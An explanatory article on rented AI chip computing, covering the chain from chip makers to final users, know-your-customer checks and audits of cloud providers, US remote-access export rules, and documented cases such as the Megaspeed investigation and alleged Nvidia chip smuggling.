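# Rented GPU computing: tracing who uses AI chips, auditing cloud providers, and what oversight means for consumers

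## What is rented GPU computing, and who stands between a chip and its user?

Rented GPU computing is the practice of paying for time on AI chips that belong to someone else. The chips are accelerators, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed for video games. Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job, and people in the industry often call all accelerators "GPUs". The customer sends programs and data to the chips over a network and gets results back.

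An AI data centre can house tens of thousands of accelerators, along with the power, cooling and wiring they need. Developers rent to avoid the upfront cost of building one, and because economies of scale make each chip cheaper to run for a company that operates many, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that the compute (total calculation) used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, outpacing the fall in hardware prices.

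Even the largest AI developers still mostly rent their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents" and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. (The unit is based on the H100, an older Nvidia chip.) The two companies own very little of that hardware. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had yet to start came to about $321.4 billion. Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for data centres of its own, is also a form of renting. Partners find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing from them for five years at $125.2 billion, according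 to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

### Ways to rent

Rental takes four main forms, which differ in how much of the machine the customer controls.

At the top end, a developer leases a whole cluster, thousands of accelerators wired together to work on one job. According to the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and its Colossus data centres, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity there through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the agreement earlier on 90 days' notice.

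Small customers rent machines by the hour. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises chips from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum, no contract and setup in about ninety seconds. The customer gets either a virtual machine (a slice of a server that behaves like a whole computer) or, for more privacy, an entire physical server. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a term that also covers leases of giant clusters.

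With a managed service, the cloud provider also runs the software that schedules jobs and recovers from failures, and the customer supplies little more than a model and some data. In the most restricted form, the customer can only send text to a model and receive an answer, with no control over the chip. Heim and colleagues exclude these model-only services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer can't use the hardware for its own purposes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may also be unable to switch the chips that run its model to research.

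### The size of the market

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers", companies with vast fleets of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This figure overstates their share of the rental business because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, Meta has no cloud division and Google keeps part of its compute for its own laboratory and products.

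Neoclouds, a tier below the hyperscalers, are cloud providers whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 GPU clouds in November 2025 and rated 84. A year later the number had apparently changed little. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, reports Elon Musk's figure of "200+", though this is a round number from a social media post rather than a systematic count. Entry is easy enough that Burch and Margulies (2026) count the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer among the newcomers. Musk expects many failures and mergers because lenders have grown wary of companies with no other income. If that happens, many chips and customer accounts will change hands.

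Hourly prices depend on the chip and on who is measuring. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap is not simply a discount. At the lower rate, a server with eight H100s costs about $526 a day, which a small firm can afford for a short project. Newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November.

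Older chips are still expensive to rent. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* cites an index on which the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. Capacity is scarce, which draws middlemen into the market.

### From the chip maker to the user

The first buyer of a chip is often a company that will never run it. Nvidia and its rivals record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI notes that this customer can be a company that builds the chips into servers and sells the servers on. Sales figures therefore give little information about where a chip ends up.

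The next party is the chips' legal owner, which may be a financing company that operates no computers. *标杆“芯片融资”交易* (董), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's June 2026 reporting, describes a deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets, raises $35 billion of debt, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. A unit of Apollo put in $800 million of equity and so in effect owns the vehicle. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and if the sale doesn't cover the debt, the chip company Broadcom pays senior lenders the difference. Forkast reports a preliminary $36 billion follow-up deal with the same structure.

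The chips are housed in data centres, where a colocation landlord rents out space and power to companies that bring their own hardware. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) reports that firms with heavy AI workloads increasingly rely on colocation. The cloud provider runs the machines and rents out time on them.

A provider may not rent to the user directly. A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it on, and sales partners do something similar for a commission. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at one such partner, World Wide Technology, who imagines renting out 1,000 B300s for a year at $5 an hour each. The customer would pay roughly $45 million, and a 5% commission would be a couple of million dollars. Large providers also resell capacity. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds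 and supplies it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, so a Microsoft customer's job can run on the chips of a company the customer has never dealt with.

The last two parties are the account holder, whose name is on the contract, and the final user, whose work the chip is doing. They may be the same person, but often they aren't. When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, for example, the shop holds the account and its customers type the questions.

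The table shows each party's usual position. One company can appear in several rows. Google, for example, designs chips, owns them and rents them out.

| Party | Owns | Controls | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The design, and chips until sale | Whom it sells to | Serial numbers and first buyers |
| Server builder | Chips and servers until delivery | Assembly and shipping | Which chips went into which server, and the delivery address |
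| Owner or financier | The chips | The right to lease, sell or repossess them | Leases, payments and collateral |
| Colocation landlord | Building and power supply | Doors, electricity and cooling | Tenants, visitors and power draw |
| Cloud provider | Sometimes the chips | Which customer gets which machine, and when access ends | Accounts, payments, chip-hours and hardware load |
| Reseller | Usually just a contract for capacity | Who gets that capacity | Its own customers and invoices |
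| Account holder | Its programs and data | Who may log in and what runs | Its staff's or customers' activity |
| Final user | Often nothing but the request | What to ask for | Usually little |

When a customer rents directly from a cloud provider and uses the chips for its own work, the provider has a fairly complete record of both the machine and its user. Each additional intermediary divides that information among more parties. With a reseller and an app maker in between, no single party's records contain both the chip's serial number and the user's name.

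The River Bend campus in Louisiana is one example. In December 2025 Hut 8 (2025), a firm with roots in bitcoin mining, announced a 15-year lease there for 245 megawatts of computing capacity, worth $7.0 billion. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Hut 8 is developing the site, the neocloud Fluidstack is leasing it and will operate the clusters, and Anthropic will use them. Google guarantees the rent for the full 15 years. The first data halls are due in early 2027, so no models are running there yet.

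Google will pay the rent if the tenant doesn't, but it is neither the landlord nor the occupant. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, describes such guarantees as a way for Google to compete with Nvidia in selling chips, and reports that the total rose from $6.5 billion to $44 billion in nine months. At River Bend, the landlord has a lease with Fluidstack and a guarantee from Google, but the machines will run another company's models. This is public knowledge because the parties announced it. When companies don't disclose their arrangements, the same facts are scattered across several companies' records, and nobody has brought them together.

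### Custody, audits and customer checks

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held or controlled a thing at each moment. Courts ask for one when a blood sample goes from a crime scene to a laboratory. Rented chips need two chains of custody, one that uses serial numbers, shipping papers and rack positions to track where the chip is, and another that uses contracts, accounts and usage logs to track who has access to the chip and is using it.

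The record of where a chip is and the record of who uses it can each be reliable without the other. A chip can sit in the same rack for five years, with flawless paperwork, while its users change every hour, so an inspector's count of the chips in a building is not evidence of who has been logging in. Conversely, a smuggled chip can serve a customer whom the operator knows by name. Both records matter in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips in bulk.

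The two records also support different remedies. Egan and Heim observe that an exporter can't call back a chip once it has left, or control what the buyer does with it. With remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it, the provider can limit or shut off use at any point. That is an advantage for anyone who wants to police rented chips, but it depends entirely on the second record, because a provider can only cut off a user it knows about.

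Epoch AI had to build separate datasets for who owns AI chips and who uses them, and its estimates of use are loose. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because, although Google is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, outsiders don't know how it divides its chips between its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

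Two checks are meant to make such records trustworthy. One is an audit, in which someone independent of the company compares evidence with a stated standard and reports the result. The standard matters as much as the auditor. Massed Compute, for example, lists SOC 2 among its credentials. SOC 2 is a type of accountants' report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, and even a sound report can leave out who those customers are.

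Know your customer (KYC) is a duty to verify who a customer is before serving it. Banks developed the practice. Stricter versions also require checking who owns the customer, up to its ultimate parent, and what the customer intends to do. When Egan and Heim proposed KYC for computing in 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access is the latest attempt to put duties on providers. KYC creates an entry in the record of use, and an audit can test whether the entry is true. KYC and audits don't help much if the verified customer quietly rents the machines to someone else.

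### The consumers at the end of the chain

Two groups of consumers depend on rented GPU computing. The first is people and small firms who rent modest amounts, such as a student training a model, a studio rendering a film, or a start-up using eight GPUs for a week. They entrust their code and data to the provider, and the prices they pay include the cost of the checks. If a provider wrongly judges one of them to be a risk, it can stop their work overnight.

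The second, much larger group is members of the public who use services that run on rented chips, mostly without knowing it. An answer from an AI tool feels like the work of one company, as Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) puts it, but the power, building, machines and cables behind it may each have a different owner. They didn't choose the landlord or the neocloud, but what they type may pass through the neocloud's machines, and the service stops if either company fails. They also have an interest in the chips they don't use, because if someone runs a fraud or a cyberattack from rented machines, the victims' chance of learning who did it depends on records that other people kept.

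## Why does renting make it hard to trace who is using a chip?

Suppose an official wants to know who is using 512 particular GPUs, which fill 64 servers in one data centre. A leasing company owns the chips, a landlord houses them, and a neocloud runs them. The neocloud has rented the whole block for a year to a reseller, which has rented it to a software company whose parent group has its headquarters in another country. Each of these roles is common. At the October 2026 H100 price of $2.74 per GPU per hour, the block costs about $34,000 a day before the reseller's margin.

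That is a lot of computing, but perhaps not enough to draw attention. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to US export-control officials, reported that customers usually had to negotiate with a provider to get more than 512 accelerators, because chips were scarce. A customer renting 512 or fewer might never have had to explain its project to anyone.

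### Five companies and one question

The leasing company has the best record of the chips, including the purchase invoice and every serial number. If an official asks who is using them, it names the neocloud that pays to lease them. The leasing company worries mainly about missed payments, so it has little reason to ask what the chips are being used for. It also has a reason to keep the lease private, because a competitor that saw the terms could offer better ones.

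When asked who is using the chips, the landlord also names the neocloud. It can confirm that the servers are in their racks and drawing power, but it can't log in to them. It also prefers discretion, since few tenants want competitors or thieves to know what is in the building. The company that owns the chips and the company that houses them can both answer fully and honestly without knowing who the user is.

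The neocloud can provide more information. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and found that they already collect names, billing addresses, card details, tax numbers, internet addresses and identity documents. But these details describe the neocloud's own customer, the reseller.

Rental contracts also leave out the chips' serial numbers. A lease has to identify each chip because the lessor may need to repossess it. A rental contract only has to promise, say, 512 GPUs of a certain type, and the neocloud will prefer this because it can then replace a broken server without amending the contract. The link between a particular chip and a particular account may then exist only in the neocloud's operating logs, and the neocloud has promised its customers confidentiality. Providers hand over records when a government makes an enforceable request,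 so an official with a court order is much better placed than a journalist to find out who is using a chip.

Only the reseller knows which company is using the block, and it has the strongest commercial reason to keep that private. It owns no chips, so much of its business's value lies in its customer list. A neocloud that saw the list could offer those customers a lower price and cut the reseller out.

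For years, US export law gave neither of them much reason to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has published opinions since 2009 that treat cloud services as outside its authority, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS on a bill that would change this. The Japanese website TIMEWELL reads the 2009 opinion as meaning that a provider need not ask a customer's nationality.

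The software company says that it is the user, and that may be the whole truth. But the company may also be running the job on its parent company's instructions, or the parent's engineers may be logging in themselves. The rental contract looks the same in each case. Companies set up foreign subsidiaries for ordinary reasons such as tax, hiring and limited liability, so the structure isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

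To find the parent, the official has to follow shareholdings from one company register to the next, and some registers don't show owners to the public. The software company's directors know who the parent is, and its bank probably does too, but the bank owes its client secrecy. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could borrow the banks' "enhanced due diligence" for their largest customers. This can extend to commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's ultimate owner, which no provider would do for someone who rents one GPU for an afternoon.

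The US rule of November 2026 addresses this gap for large volumes of computing. The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and companies must check both direct and indirect ownership. In a chain like this one, though, the neocloud would have to get information about a company it has never dealt with from a reseller that doesn't want to provide it.

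The official may fail to find out who is using the chip even if none of the five companies lies, because each step of the trace depends on a company's help. Without the neocloud's help, the official can identify only the neocloud. With it, the official can identify the reseller, and if the reseller also helps, a subsidiary whose parent may still be unknown.

### One chip, many users

The 512 GPUs at least have one user for a whole year, but many rented chips change users far more often. Heim and Egan note that accelerators usually serve one customer at a time, so there is normally one account to find at any moment. Over a year, though, 512 GPUs provide about 4.5 million GPU-hours, and if the neocloud rents by the hour, each GPU-hour could belong to a different account.

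Identifying who used a rented chip requires a date and time. The provider can then find the customer in its billing data, which Heim and colleagues consider difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. But the provider will hesitate to hand over a chip's log, because the log covers every other customer who used the chip, and the provider owes them confidentiality too. If the provider splits a chip among several small customers at once, the exact time isn't enough, and the log must also show which slice each account had.

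An account can also have many users. For example, a university can rent eight GPUs under one account and let forty students use them. Only the university knows which student ran which job, and it has privacy duties towards all of them.

A chip running a hosted model, such as the one behind a shop's chatbot, may serve dozens of unrelated people in a single second, because the model company's software processes many users' questions together. The cloud provider's records show only the model company as the customer. If anyone has the users' names, it is probably the shop, which may well have promised to protect them.

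In Europe it also has a legal duty to do so. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law protects individuals and typically puts fewer limits on information about companies. An official who asks which company rented a cluster should therefore face fewer legal obstacles than one who asks which people used the chatbot running on it.

Lawmakers haven't settled whether sending questions to a model counts as access to the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which IAPS analyses, would give BIS clear authority over cloud services. The House version appears to cover hosted software, while the Senate's covers only raw machine rental. IAPS objects that the Senate text leaves out managed services, although customers can train models on those too. If providers keep only the records that the law requires, the records of the same work could differ depending on whether the customer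 rented raw machines or used a managed service.

### One user, many providers

Customers often rent from several providers at once, for reasons such as price, outages and chip shortages. Each provider then has an accurate record of the computing it supplied, but only the customer knows the total.

Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take at least 48,000 H100s running for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. On the same assumptions, the 512 GPUs in the example would need about 15 years. But a customer who rented one such block from each of 94 providers would have enough chips for the run, and no provider would have reason to suspect that its block was part of something large.

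A single training run is hard to split up this way. Its chips constantly exchange results over very fast links, which is why Heim and Egan expected the largest runs to need one interconnected cluster. However, Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists the spreading of large runs across several data centres as one of the problems facing any control on cloud access. Serving a finished model to the public is much easier to divide because copies can run independently in many places, and so is a research programme made up of many small experiments. Splitting work therefore leaves a bigger gap in the record of everyday AI use than in the record of giant training runs.

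Providers could share information about their customers, but a customer's usage is commercially sensitive, and competitors who exchange such information may breach antitrust law. Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It only works if the customer appears under the same name on both lists, so a corporate group that rents from each provider through a different subsidiary won't be matched unless both providers have already traced the ultimate parent.

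The November rule adds up computing across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. That definition fits one operator with several sites, but it poorly fits two rival providers that share a customer.

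### Borders and deleted logs

Tracing is harder when the five companies are in different countries. An official can usually order a company at home to produce its records, but a reseller abroad may be free to refuse, and its country's privacy or secrecy laws may even forbid it to comply. The official then has to ask that country's government for help, and that government may have reasons to protect a local business.

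Tracing a rental also gets harder over time. Heim and colleagues found that providers set retention periods according to how sensitive a record is and what they need it for, so the records of a single rental can expire at different times. Suppose the neocloud deletes its operating logs after 90 days, while the reseller keeps its invoices for seven years for tax purposes. An official who asks ten months after the rental ends can still prove that the software company paid for 512 GPUs and that the leasing company owned 512 GPUs, but can no longer prove that they were the same GPUs.

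Gaps like these make even national totals uncertain. Before November 2026, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China but left rental largely open. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything available to rent after other known uses, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. If providers track the real number, King doesn't know of them sharing it with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also had to guess this number, argues that the government should have some way to look into cloud providers' operations, even if it doesn't want to obstruct them.

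### Comparison with a shipped chip

A chip shipped to a buyer is easier to trace than one that is rented. It has a serial number and can only be in one place at a time. The seller issues an invoice, the carrier a waybill, and customs authorities collect declarations. These parties have different interests, so a false entry by one may conflict with another's paperwork.

A user can log in to a chip from abroad without filing any declaration, and people in ten countries can use the same chip in one day. TIMEWELL explains that under US law an "export" requires moving something or disclosing technology, and running a calculation for a foreign customer does neither. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access a path of least resistance for organisations that can't buy the chips.

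Shipping records are only reliable up to delivery, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The serial numbers on those chips did not prevent the smuggling. Providers add to the access record with every rental for as long as the chip works, but that record is private and customs officers never see it.

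The US government has started to link records of who receives a chip with records of who uses it remotely. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, makes it a condition that the final recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

### Is a rented chip easier to control than a sold one?

Some analysts think the US should rent out chips rather than sell them because renting gives it more control. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) repeats Egan and Heim's point that the provider can cut off access, and adds two more advantages. Customers find it harder to pass rented access on to others, and every renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas buyers replace their chips only every three to four years. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* makes a similar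 case, specifically for renting out chips in US data centres.

The first two columns of answers below follow Heim and Egan's point-by-point comparison of the two kinds of control. The last column answers the same questions for the 512 GPUs.

| What a government may want to control | Sold chip | Chip rented directly | The 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country has access | First destination only | Yes, if the provider checks its users | The country of the building, but not of the user |
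| Who uses it | First buyer only | Yes, through KYC | The neocloud knows only the reseller |
| What for | No | Partly, because the provider can see the scale of use | The neocloud can see the scale, but not whose project it is |
| Changes after the deal | No | The provider can limit or stop use | The neocloud can stop the whole block |

Advocates of renting are right that a provider can cut off access to its chips. The neocloud can shut down all 512 GPUs without knowing who is using them. But if it can identify only the reseller's account, it has to cut off everyone the reseller serves. That is one company in the example, but with another reseller it could be two hundred small firms that had no part in whatever prompted the shutdown.

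RAND's claim that customers can't easily pass access on is weaker, because resellers do this, and the neocloud in the example agreed to it. A provider can forbid resale, but it then has to notice when a customer breaks the contract.

Renewals give a provider frequent chances to refuse a customer only if contracts are short. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. That is longer than RAND's own figure for the life of a chip, so under those contracts a chip seller would get its next chance to refuse before a provider would.

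Tracing a chip's user depends most on whose orders the operator has to follow. When a US company rents a cluster in the US directly to a large customer, it knows who holds the account, and the government can compel it to hand over records. Tan adds that US surveillance law allows the government to collect intelligence from US cloud providers on foreigners abroad. In that situation, renting gives the government far more control than a sale would, provided the law also lets it order the company to cut off the customer's access. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies mostly rent in other countries.

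Abroad, the operator may be a local company that has already paid for its chips. The main threat the US can make is to deny it more chips, and that threat weakens as Chinese alternatives improve. Tan also warns that the US can cut off cloud access only once, because doing so may push China to build its own chips faster. Threatening a cut-off without ordering one may preserve US leverage, but the customer can keep using the chips in the meantime.

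Even a successful cut-off prevents only future use. If the software company has already finished training its model, it may have copied the model to its own computers. The neocloud can't take back that copy, just as a seller can't take back a chip it has sold.

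## What do the documented cases show?

Since 2024, US officials have been trying to fill gaps between companies' records in their investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud provider that grew in under three years into Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. They want to know whether Megaspeed shipped chips to China without a licence, and whether it is in practice a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting from December 2025. Locating the chips would not settle the second question, because Megaspeed could be under Chinese control even if every chip is still in its rack.

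Megaspeed says it complies with US export law. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company.

### Megaspeed's owners and suppliers

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), in March 2023 the Singapore company dropped the name 7Road International and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, ownership passed to Swiftdata, a newly founded Singapore company. Tan Yong Pong is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Journalists who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm.

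The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) explains that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still belonged to a Chinese parent. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders. Corporate records seem to support this, but they don't show who put up the money, and the newspaper's reporters couldn't find out. A human resources manager told them that most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, lists Megaspeed as a case of opaque ownership.

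Malaysian import records list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of it came from Aivres, a server company in California that also had a Chinese parent. The data firm WireScreen identifies the parent as Inspur, which the US put on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods to a company on that list, but Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is a US company.

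Shipment records can be very detailed. One shows that Aivres sent Speedmatrix $25.4 million of servers by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024, and it lists the server model and its chip, the H800. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, but the US restricted it in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Sellers then needed other buyers for leftover stock, so a sale to Malaysia isn't suspicious in itself. However, at the address listed for Speedmatrix, reporters found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. The import data show the servers entering Malaysia, but tracing them further depends mostly on Megaspeed.

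The $2 billion covers one subsidiary over one year. Liang cites Bloomberg's total of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware for all of Megaspeed's affiliates by November 2025. Crypto News Navigator puts the number of GPUs at 136,000.

### From the first inspection to the criminal investigation

An official from BIS, the US export-control agency, visited Megaspeed's data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor in September 2024 because the company was buying so much, and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. This worried US officials because some buyers show inspectors the goods and later ship them elsewhere, The New York Times reports. There could also be an innocent explanation, since deliveries had begun less than three months earlier and new data centres take time to fit out. The officials passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities. Megaspeed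 kept buying, and roughly half of the $2 billion of hardware arrived after the visit.

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation that followed in a joint statement. In May 2025, about eight months after the visit, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check (an official visit to verify that the location and use of exported goods match what the buyer stated) and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not say what the agents found.

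Nvidia's public account in October 2025 was less complete. It told The New York Times that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and had seen no evidence of diversion. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud, which is hard to reconcile with billions of dollars of purchases. It also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, but didn't explain why. According to the later joint statement, Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June, which is probably the reason.

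Two months later, Bloomberg compared the import records with what visitors had seen. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary, Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

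This is the strongest public evidence that chips are missing, but it doesn't show where they went. The 136,000 includes older types as well as Blackwells, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Chips could also be in a warehouse or a building that the visitors didn't enter. Megaspeed had sent some to Indonesia, where police raided its unit in early 2026 at US request and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs, according to a Hindustan Times headline that accompanies *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The raid makes it less likely that the missing chips were simply in Indonesia, though police could only see what was there that day.

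### The blacklisting and the lost leases

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Two are in Singapore. Swiftdata is Megaspeed's parent, and Apex Enterprise Solutions is an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. The others are Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, Megaspeed (Thailand), and PT Megaspeed International, which the rule places in Malaysia although "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the listed companies.

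BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that any diversion had occurred. About a week earlier, Megaspeed had said that its business was lawful and that a US law firm would check its compliance and inventory all its GPUs. Bot Mutiny reports that Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. An inventory by serial number, checked against Nvidia's and Aivres's records, would be much better evidence of where the chips are than anything published so far.

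Megaspeed's landlords moved to cut ties with it without waiting for a finding. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, replaced Megaspeed at its Malaysian site with another cloud provider, Zenlayer, in February 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). DayOne, a Singapore company that had leased 18 megawatts of Malaysian capacity to Speedmatrix, began contacting its lenders on 24 November and told them it would end the relationship within 90 days. Bloomberg reported DayOne's plans from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

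DayOne had financial reasons to cut ties with Megaspeed. It wants to sell shares in the US, and investors would expect it to cut every link first. The lease was also a small loss, at under 1% of DayOne's roughly 2.3 gigawatts of bookings (Faisal, 2026, *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*). Malaysia's trade ministry said its investment agency would advise data centres not to host or serve the listed companies.

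The lease's 18 megawatts could power about 13,000 H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. That is roughly a tenth of the GPUs that Megaspeed imported. When the lease ends, any servers in DayOne's building will have to move or change hands. If investigators haven't recorded the serial numbers by then, they could lose track of the chips.

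### Chips that crossed the border

Other cases involve clearer allegations of smuggling. The largest concerns Supermicro, a US server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom they accuse of directing a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. At the price Megaspeed's affiliates paid, about $34,000 per GPU including the server, $2.5 billion would buy around 74,000 GPUs.

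A second group allegedly worked inside the US and tried to smuggle around 7,000 chips. Two defendants, Gong and Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Police also stopped two smaller attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 separate H200 chips. In all, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

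Singapore police arrested nine people in February 2025 over misleading claims about where servers with Nvidia chips would end up. Because many companies stand between Nvidia and the final buyer, Nvidia may never see a false statement that buyer makes. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Nvidia had asked the server makers Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

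An inspector can accurately record where chips are, but the record becomes wrong if they are moved after the visit. Tom's Hardware describes schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia, passed audits there and then shipped the GPUs onward.

### Chinese firms that rented chips abroad

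Renting chips remotely, unlike smuggling them, was mostly legal before November 2026. Thairath Online, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that US rules let Megaspeed rent its chips to Chinese firms for use outside China. The Chinese company Alibaba leased capacity from Megaspeed, so it could use some of those chips without anyone smuggling them.

However, The New York Times notes that the arrangement could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. This makes the financial arrangement between Alibaba's Apex and Speedmatrix important. A customer that pays a monthly fee for computing is renting it, but if the customer also finances the purchase of the servers, investigators may suspect that it is the real buyer, even though the machines and logins look the same in both cases. Financing alone doesn't prove this, because customers of neoclouds often support a provider's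 borrowing for ordinary commercial reasons, as Google does at River Bend.

In another case, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, which they planned to use to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres. The Wall Street Journal first reported the case, and Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia's government was looking into it. Because the case involved no chip exports, customs records of chip shipments would show nothing unusual. The job could also have looked local to the data centre's operator, because there was no large transfer of data from China.

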